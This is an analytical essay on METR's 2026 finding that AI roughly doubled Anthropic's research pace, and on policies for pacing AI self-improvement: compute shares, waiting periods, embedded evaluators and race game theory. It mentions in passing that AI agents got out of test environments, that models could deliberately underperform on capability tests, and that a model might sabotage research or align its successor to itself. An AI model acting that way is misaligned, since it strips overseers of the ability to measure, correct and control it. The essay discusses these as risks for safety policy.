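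It matters a great deal for the transition whether AI progress jumps once or stays faster. A single jump brings every later model forward by the same number of months, while a lasting faster rate shortens the time between each level of capability and the next.

METR had not expected this result. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research gets harder and progress depends on growing amounts of compute, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably to compensate. Thezvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR changed its view in response to the evidence, which is mildly reassuring about its judgement, though some of its team still disagreed with the conclusion.

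### How METR attributes the acceleration to AI

Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress includes the effect of that growth. Compute can explain an acceleration only if compute growth itself sped up. If a company triples its training compute every year and each tripling adds six points to its models' scores, compute contributes a constant six points a year. If total progress then rises from 10 points a year to 19, the extra nine must come from something else.

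METR saw Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of its work and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. That doesn't show that AI caused it, because Anthropic could also have hired more people, run more experiments, or had good ideas without help from AI. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up.

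By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It calls this figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on it. If the 80% refers to the increase in speed, AI's contribution still depends on how large the increase is:

| Pace compared with before | AI's share of the increase | What AI adds | Pace without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 0.24 | 1.06 |
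| 2 times | 80% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 times | 80% | 1.6 | 1.4 |

So even if METR is exactly right about the 80%, AI could be increasing Anthropic's speed by 25% or by more than 150%.

The interviews suggest how AI might have such an effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher recalled that some experiments used to go untried because writing the code would have taken a day or two. Now that AI writes the code, the researcher tries far more ideas. They still choose what to try, but a bad idea wastes much less of their time.

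In an informal emoji poll on the messaging service Slack in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model sped up their work about 12 times on average. The Indian Express notes that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered such polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from the company's rate of progress.

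Even an accurate answer of 12 would be compatible with METR's estimate. If 55% of the work that limits progress went 12 times as fast with AI and the other 45% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. For example, writing code faster doesn't shorten the time a researcher spends waiting for a training run.

METR (2026) had already objected to Anthropic's use of surveys in May, when it reviewed an earlier risk report that relied partly on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own earlier research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated, which is much like the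 situation METR described in November.

Code output is a less subjective measure, but it also needs interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a note that other people at METR disagree with, calculated what this implies about a researcher's total output. Because coding is only part of the job, total output rises by less than eight times, but it more than doubles in every standard economic model he tried. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. If AI writes wordier code than people do, the increase is smaller. Kwa discloses that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

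### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

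The redactions make the finding about bottlenecks the hardest to assess. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in this finding. Without the details, readers can't judge which limit came closest to being a bottleneck, or how close it came. They also can't judge how METR got from a benchmark trend with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 to its overall estimate.

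Thezvi reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be so, but METR also warns that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to combine them. Publishing the hidden evidence might therefore have widened the disagreement. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

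In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The second reason is serious, because a published recipe for faster research could shorten the transition for every company at once. But it doesn't explain why an independent reviewer bound to secrecy couldn't examine the unredacted version.

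METR's independence was considerable but not complete. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could reduce its future access to companies. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the assessment measures how fast capabilities are improving but not whether safety research gets the resources to keep up.

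### Anthropic's statements about its own pace

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. From one of the company's leading indicators, METR calculated a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

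METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed while the risk is still low.

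In early November, Anthropic gave a stronger warning in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before first selling shares to the public. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires roughly a doubling of its earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks from reading it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

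The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish "imminently" from "already". If the best estimate is about two and the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, nobody can say with confidence whether the company is above or below two. The filing's wording is also weak evidence about timing, because companies list possible risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company that thought the threshold was several months away might well have used the same words.

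On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its thresholds. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

### How much of the research AI does by itself

Staff told METR that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people, not by working alone. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. The recursion is therefore still weak in Ball's sense, with people specifying the tasks.

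Anthropic measures autonomy separately, by the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under a person's supervision. In September, the company estimated that this share had risen from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the share could change if Claude became more or less generous in judging its own work, even if the work stayed the same.

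Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If Claude's share is 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which is more usual when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% around late January 2027. Two points aren't enough to tell which curve is right. The last few per cent may also be the hardest, if they include deciding what to work on.

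OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, quoted in The Indian Express, is a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, which is a company target rather than an independent forecast.

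The best published test of whether AI can carry out a whole piece of research gave a negative result. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

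Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and an author may judge an answer harshly because it differs from his own. The companies' best models have also improved since July. But the result fits METR's account well. Agents that can do all the engineering can save a research team a lot of time, even if none of them could produce an acceptable paper alone. The pace of research can therefore double while people still do most of the judging, so it is a poor measure of how close people are to losing control of the work.

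### Reasons to doubt the doubling

One objection is that higher spending on running the models may explain much of the gain. A model can often score higher on a benchmark if it spends longer on each problem, or if several agents try and the best answer counts. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but running a model is a separate expense. METR did see how much agents spent on a sample of tasks, so it could check this to some extent. If higher spending did explain much of the gain, the models' abilities would still be real, but the company couldn't keep improving them at the same rate for long by spending ten times as much per task every year.

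Another objection is that the benchmarks contain the kind of task AI is best at. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concedes the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" ones. METR partly answers this by pointing out that growth in AECI has sometimes understated how quickly AI's real-world effects were growing, and that the benchmarks are close to saturation, which makes further progress harder to detect.

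The baseline may be a more serious problem. METR accepts that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. If Anthropic's normal rate was a third higher than the rate METR measured for those years, its recent progress would be an acceleration of about 1.4 times, which is also what METR found when it included other developers' models. The unreleased models are good evidence against the idea that Anthropic made only one jump, but they don't show that the earlier rate was normal.

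The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in September, before METR published its assessment, that the public data showed little sign of an intelligence explosion. On his reading, OpenAI's results on real research tasks had stayed flat while its models' benchmark scores rose. That is what one would expect if AI were improving faster at well-specified tasks than at research as a whole. It counts against the assumption that a doubling in well-specified tasks means a doubling in research overall, but it doesn't contradict METR's finding, which is about Anthropic and covers only well-specified tasks.

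These objections make a reasonable case that "about two" could easily be 1.4, and that a number for benchmarks doesn't measure progress in general. None makes a good case that Anthropic hasn't sped up at all. Only the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, is close to no speedup, and the interviews, surveys and code all suggest, if only loosely, that there has been one.

### Forecasts and the disagreement behind them

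Forecasters have made predictions about different events. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, gave odds for an AI that builds its successor with no human involvement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Cotra extrapolated from METR's assessment.

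| Forecaster | When stated | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | June 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | June 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
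| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a "naive extrapolation" in which acceleration compounds |

Clark and the institute's panel made their forecasts before METR's assessment, so they might answer differently now. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. But part of the twenty-year gap exists because the forecasters were answering different questions. An AI that could build its own successor but was only a mediocre lawyer would not meet the institute's definition. Cotra's figure is conditional on the acceleration compounding, which is what people disagree about.

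The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, focuses on the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In April 2026, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Thezvi thinks that the pace METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of rapid self-improvement. Being ahead now doesn't show that the scenario's later events will happen, because the most dramatic ones depend on AI going from assisting researchers to replacing them.

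More data may not resolve the disagreement among these forecasters. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers know more about unreleased models, but people who already believed in rapid progress may also have been more likely to take jobs at these companies.

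A January 2026 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how AI research works. People with opposite views can therefore interpret the same new evidence as consistent with what they already believe.

Two views of what drives AI progress would both have predicted roughly the doubling that METR found in 2026. People who think progress depends mainly on how many ideas researchers can try would see the doubling as the start of a loop, in which better AI lets researchers try more ideas, which leads to better AI again. They would expect the pace to keep rising in 2027. People who think progress depends mainly on large, slow experiments would say that AI has made coding much easier, which can happen only once, and that the experiments will soon limit the pace. They would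 expect it to settle near its present level in 2027. Another year of measurements made in the same way would be much better evidence than further argument about the 2026 result.

### What a doubled pace implies about the transition

In the worked example from the start, with the danger threshold at 60 and the assurance threshold at 80, progress of 10 points a year gave a transition of two years. If METR's estimate applied to that scale, the transition would shrink as follows:

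| Pace compared with before | Length of the transition |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24 months |
| 1.3 times | 18 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 8 months |
| 2 times at the start, then doubling every year | 9 months |

In this example, uncertainty about today's pace matters more than whether the pace keeps rising. Starting at 3 instead of 1.3 shortens the time between the thresholds by ten months, while continued acceleration from a start of 2 shortens it by only three. Continued acceleration would matter more if the thresholds were further apart.

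The table assumes that work on both thresholds speeds up equally, but METR's evidence gives reason to doubt this. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, which include much of hacking. Deciding whether a model is trustworthy is among the least well-specified tasks. Suppose people need two years of safety research after AI passes the danger threshold, and AI makes that research only 1.3 times as fast while doubling the pace of capabilities progress. The transition then lasts about 18 months instead of 24, but the systems gain 31 points instead of 20.

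METR's figures also don't show that self-improvement can sustain itself. Anthropic was still hiring and adding chips while its pace doubled, and the figures don't show what would have happened without the extra staff and chips. They also don't measure how far the latest models are from either threshold, or how fast other companies are moving. But given these figures, it would be unwise to plan on the pace of 2024. A safety programme that Anthropic designed in 2024 to finish three generations ahead of some dangerous capability may now have half the calendar time it was meant to have, unless the programme has sped up too.

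## Whether to lengthen the transition, and how

If AI has halved the calendar time a safety programme was counting on, slowing AI down would give people more time to prepare for the late stage. But they would also spend longer living with dangerous systems that nobody has good grounds to trust, so a slower transition isn't necessarily safer. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and thought they wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause now.

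### Preparation against exposure

Suppose that a transition of T months carries a risk h of catastrophe each month, and that the late stage then fails with probability f. The chance of a good outcome is

(1 − h)ᵀ × (1 − f).

Let a 6-month transition lead to a late stage that fails 40% of the time. A 24-month transition leads to one that fails only 10% of the time, because people have had four times as long to work on safety. The chances of a good outcome are then:

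| Risk per month | 6-month transition | 24-month transition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 56% | 71% |
| 3% | 50% | 43% |

The longer transition is much better than the shorter one at a risk of 1% a month and worse at 3%. They are equally good at about 2.2%.

These numbers are invented. Real ones would require knowing how dangerous a month with such systems is, and how much another month of work reduces the chance that the late stage fails. Nobody has measured either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that researchers can learn a lot from today's models. This is a good reason to think that extra time is worth more than it used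 to be, but it doesn't establish how much more.

The formula gives a test for adding one more month. If the late stage would have a 20% chance of failing if it began now, and the monthly risk is 3%, the extra month has to cut that chance by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. At a monthly risk of 1%, a cut of about 0.8 points is enough.

Slowing down can also lower the monthly risk. If systems stay weaker for longer, each month is probably less dangerous. Suppose the monthly risk is 3% in the short transition and 1.5% in the long one. The long transition then has a 63% chance of ending well, compared with 50% for the short one. But a company that keeps building stronger models and only delays their release gets little of this benefit, because its staff and AI agents use those models before release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying release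 unless developers also delay development and internal use.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a rare attempt to put numbers on the choice, though only as an example. It supposes that AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outdoing top experts at nearly every mental task, and that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Good regulation might cut that risk to about 40%. The project converts the 40% into a limit of roughly 1% risk a month for each of three companies. That limit keeps the total at about 40% if the whole period lasts about 17 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the same total.

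### What the companies' thresholds measure

The large AI companies have already promised to strengthen their safeguards when a model reaches certain capability levels. They measure different things for self-improvement.

A company reaches Anthropic's threshold when AI has roughly doubled the company's earlier rate of progress. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels. A model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which OpenAI would recognise either by an agent that outdoes human research scientists or by new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for AI that has made progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for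 AI that could replace, at about the same cost, any team of Google researchers working to improve AI.

A model can't evade a threshold for pace by deliberately doing badly on tests, but the company learns that it has crossed the threshold only after the progress has happened. Thresholds for ability can give earlier warning, provided that the model doesn't hold back in the tests. The companies also set their thresholds for pace far apart. OpenAI looks for a fivefold speed-up, which is two and a half times Anthropic's doubled pace.

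Each company currently decides mostly for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, and it can rewrite the threshold afterwards. Outsiders can check only if the company shows them private data, as Anthropic did for METR. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law that would let authorities block the training or use of a model that passes a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the levels, and he proposes no values. The law would also have to account for jumps in capability between one generation and the next.

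### Limits on computing power

Limits on computing power are easier to check than limits on capability, because the chips in a data centre are easy to count and capability is hard to measure. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on running existing models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making AI more capable. Companies could still earn plenty of money from the outside customers.

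Safety research and capability research overlap, and a company knows much better than a regulator which it is doing. The project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that used its safety share for capability research would then pay for all of that research and give the results to its competitors. But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best methods out of its safety experiments, which makes the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. The project therefore suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it if the arrangement works.

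Auditors inside the company would check the allocation, but they could miss some tricks. A company might pay a customer to produce training data with the company's models and send it back, so the project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. If a regulator reserved all computing power for customers, which would amount to a pause, a company could still prepare data in advance, and human researchers could find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

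A fixed share also adds most of its extra time at fairly low levels of capability, as the project admits. The project would rather slow down later, when going too fast is riskier and AI can do more useful safety research. Under the formula above, extra months at that stage are more valuable but probably also more dangerous, so this preference is right only if AI's help with safety grows faster than the danger it poses.

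### Making a new model wait

A required delay limits how soon a company may use a new model to help build the next one, but not what it may build. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic has begun a much milder experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) also calls for legal speed limits to prevent fully autonomous RSI. Amodei has in mind a delay of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

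Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once RSI takes off. Over six generations, the different waits could add at most the following, and the AI doing the research would lag behind the newest model by a certain number of points on the report's imaginary scale:

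| Required wait | Most it can add over six generations | Lag if AI gains 10 points a year | Lag if AI gains 60 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12 weeks | 0.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 90 days | 18 months | 2.5 points | 15 points |
| 9 months | 4.5 years | 7.5 points | 45 points |

The added time is an upper limit on the slowdown, because the company keeps working with older models during the wait. If those models are nearly as good as the new one, the rule slows the company very little. The rule becomes much more restrictive when AI is improving fast. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who don't believe in rapid self-improvement can accept a rule they expect to have little effect. The delay also postpones when a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself, and it gives people time to examine the model before it can influence the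 next one.

To enforce the rule, an auditor has to examine a model's work and decide whether it counts as AI research. Exceptions make this harder. Anthropic exempts work on alignment and security, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself draws the line between that work and capability research. A company could also avoid the wait by improving a model in many small updates, none of which counts as a new frontier model. A rule that applied to the combined updates since the last inspection would be harder to avoid than one that applied to each release separately.

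### Evaluators inside the companies

Each of these rules needs someone who can see what the company is doing. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as banks sometimes give their supervisors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying the evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its own practices. They would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. OpenAI has also promised to accept such evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with them.

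Evaluators measure whether a company keeps its commitments, but they don't slow development themselves, and their measurements are of limited use if the company has promised little. They also depend on the company for access, and METR's experience with redactions shows how much they may see without being able to tell the public. An evaluator who finds a serious problem needs to be able to report it to someone who can stop the work.

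The AI Futures Project would eventually give risk estimates a bigger role. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk each company runs over a given period, and the government would set a maximum. This would reward a company for making its AI safer as well as for going slowly. For instance, if a company caught a model trying to align its successor to itself, it would be sensible to withdraw that model, but a limit on computing power wouldn't require this. However, risk estimates are matters of judgement, and companies would press the assessors for low ones. A government could also use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. A computing limit is cruder, but it applies equally to everyone and violations are much easier to prove.

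### What stopped in 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, mostly after AI agents had got out of their test environments.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training by trial and error of its latest models for release | Two weeks | The company's largest planned training run of this kind, also on hold, began on 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and the riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September |
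| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and use with tools of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards | It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 | The delay is still in force, while small-scale research continues |

Anthropic's latest delay is the most interesting of these because, according to Amodei, no incident caused it. Mynavi News reports that the company wants to protect the new model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

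Nobody outside Anthropic can check how long the delay is. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training starts. The blog accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risks. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, and its competitors didn't wait. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

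These pauses show that companies can interrupt valuable work for safety and then resume it. Most lasted weeks, covered particular kinds of work and ended when the company chose, so they are weak evidence about whether rivals could keep to a slower pace together for a year. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's first essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he nevertheless thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would leave the most capable models running inside the companies.

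### Conitzer's two-player game

Whether companies or countries can slow down together depends on what each gains by going ahead alone. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains 1, but even if only one starts, both suffer an expected damage of r (here r does not mean the returns to research). If both start, the expected damage to each could be as high as 2r if the risks add up, or as low as r if the same catastrophe happens or fails to happen however many players start.

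The table gives one player's payoffs. The game is symmetrical, so the other player faces the same ones.

| r | Risks add up? | Both start | You alone start | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Yes | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Yes | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both start and lose |
| 3/2 | Yes | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither starts |
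| 1/4 | No | 3/4 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | No | 1/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both start and gain |
| 3/2 | No | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Either both start or neither does |

In the second row, if the other player starts, you lose 3/4 by holding back and only 1/2 by starting. If he holds back, you gain 1/4 by starting and nothing otherwise. So you both start whatever the other does, though you would both prefer that neither did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Not all AI races take this form, though people often assume they do. When r is 3/2 and the risks add up, starting leaves you 1/2 worse off whatever the other player does, so a rational player holds back even with a reckless rival.

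In the last row, you should hold back if you expect the other player to do so. If you expect him to start, any catastrophe will come anyway, so you may as well have the benefits. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in one house that may be dangerously flammable. Neither would light candles if he lived there alone, but each keeps doing so because the other does. Conitzer suspects they could get into this silly position only gradually, having started with tiny candles. Similarly, AI companies became used to everyone pressing on at a time when it was much less dangerous.

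Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between the two extremes. Suppose the second RSI process adds a fraction s of the damage done by the first. If r is 3/2, the game remains a Stag Hunt as long as s is below two-thirds. Above that, each player does better to hold back even if the other goes ahead. So the popular argument for going ahead because a rival will anyway works only if another project adds fairly little to the danger.

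### When assurance is enough

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to hold back isn't enough, because you gain 1/4 by cheating even if you are certain that the other player will hold back. To keep both players from cheating, an agreement needs a penalty of more than 1/4, or more than 1/2 if an inspector catches only half of the cheats.

In the Stag Hunt, neither player wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so each only needs enough assurance that the other will keep it. At r = 3/2, a player who starts loses 1/2 for certain, while a player who holds back loses 3/2 if the other starts. Holding back is therefore the better choice for a player who is more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back too. If r rises to 3, a player needs to be only one-third sure, because the catastrophe is so bad that even a modest chance of avoiding it is worth the risk of being left behind.

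Assurance requires both good intentions and a way for players to find out what the others are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology step by step, with each step making a disaster more likely. When the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival does. If each can immediately see what the other does, and both know that the other is rational, they stop. If they learn of each other's actions too slowly, they may race until the disaster happens. If they trust each other too little, they are certain to do so, however closely they monitor each other.

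Better monitoring can even do harm. Clark explains in *Import AI 468* that when firms trust each other moderately, faster news about a rival means a firm loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. If both wait, neither stops. Even faster news removes this problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) add in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities until release. This is a good reason to let evaluators see a company's internal models rather than rely on the models it sells.

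The players may also disagree about r. Suppose you think it is 3/2 and the other player thinks it is 1/4. He will start whatever you do, and in the last row's game you should then start too, so one optimist is enough to make both players start. Agreeing on evidence about the danger may therefore be as useful as agreeing on rules.

The incentive to go first is probably very strong. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how large the monthly gain from slowing down must be before a laboratory would slow down. The threshold is 0.25% for laboratories that coordinate and 8.3%, or 33 times as much, for a laboratory in a race. Only half a percentage point of the difference arises because the racing laboratory ignores the danger to its rivals, while about 7.5 points come from the fear of losing the prize to someone else. If these figures are roughly right, making companies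 pay for the damage they cause would help much less than ensuring that none of them loses its place by slowing down.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company could promise not to advance faster than it can safely manage, unless keeping the promise would leave it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This is a sensible strategy in a Stag Hunt, where each player does best to cooperate if the others do. But if every company has such an exception and considers itself the cautious one, nobody slows down. Amodei argues that a company can also lead by example, because its rivals copy responsible practices to attract staff. Thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to the top on safety also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that the resulting safety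 standards aren't high enough to make up for it.

### Whether to ban self-improvement

The simplest way to stop the loop would be to ban companies from using AI to improve AI. Dean Ball argues against this in Hyperdimensional, partly because weak recursion is common in the history of technology. AI's dangerous abilities also have good uses, since an AI that is better at designing chemicals may find new materials as well as poisons. The security holes that AI finds in software were already there, and hostile states may have known about them. A ban would also hurt safety, because every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents, protect its networks and do alignment research.

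The last of these arguments is the best against a complete ban, but it doesn't count against a waiting period that exempts safety work. The point about software is weaker, because a vulnerability that only a few skilled people could find is less dangerous than one that thousands of agents can find in an afternoon, at least until someone fixes it. Ball accepts that AI-assisted research could make the most capable systems considerably riskier over the coming year or so. He prefers to address this with embedded evaluators, audits, good security and public incident reports.

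He takes a different view of fully autonomous RSI and supports laws worldwide to keep people in practical control of how companies develop AI. Amodei agrees, and Freedom Bunker quotes him as calling fully autonomous RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The case for a ban is fairly strong. No company can yet build a successor without people, so a ban now would change little for them, and it is easier to forbid something before businesses depend on it. People also can't yet tell whether a system can be trusted to build its successor on its own, and a mistake might be impossible to undo.

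A ban would be easy to evade, however, if it only required a person to approve each step. The law would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, and perhaps require them to show that they understand the work, as comprehension audits would. A ban also wouldn't deal with systems that become dangerous while people are still directing the research, so it can't replace the other safeguards. Freedom Bunker reports a political objection from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who says that Amodei's plan relies on officials whom nobody has aligned and would let rich companies write rules that keep out new competitors. His objection supports keeping the law narrow and letting courts review the officials' decisions, but it hardly justifies letting a company hand over its research to a machine.

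Häggström thinks all this is much too timid. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, not just slow down. He is right if the edge is close and nobody can see it. But stopping helps only if other developers stop too, or if falling behind them is less dangerous than going over the edge.

### What to do before anyone knows

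Governments have to decide how to prepare before they know which of these views is right. Sarma and colleagues at RAND looked for policies that would work reasonably well across a range of futures. They point out that companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement comes from ideas AI generates. Such reports would be useful whether progress is fast or slow, and they would be a small burden compared with a pause.

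The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favours "if-then" pacing in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026). Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and how much of it would be too much. If a company exceeded that limit, the government would encourage it to shift people and computing power towards safety research, stronger defences or wider use of existing AI. IFP expects that AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

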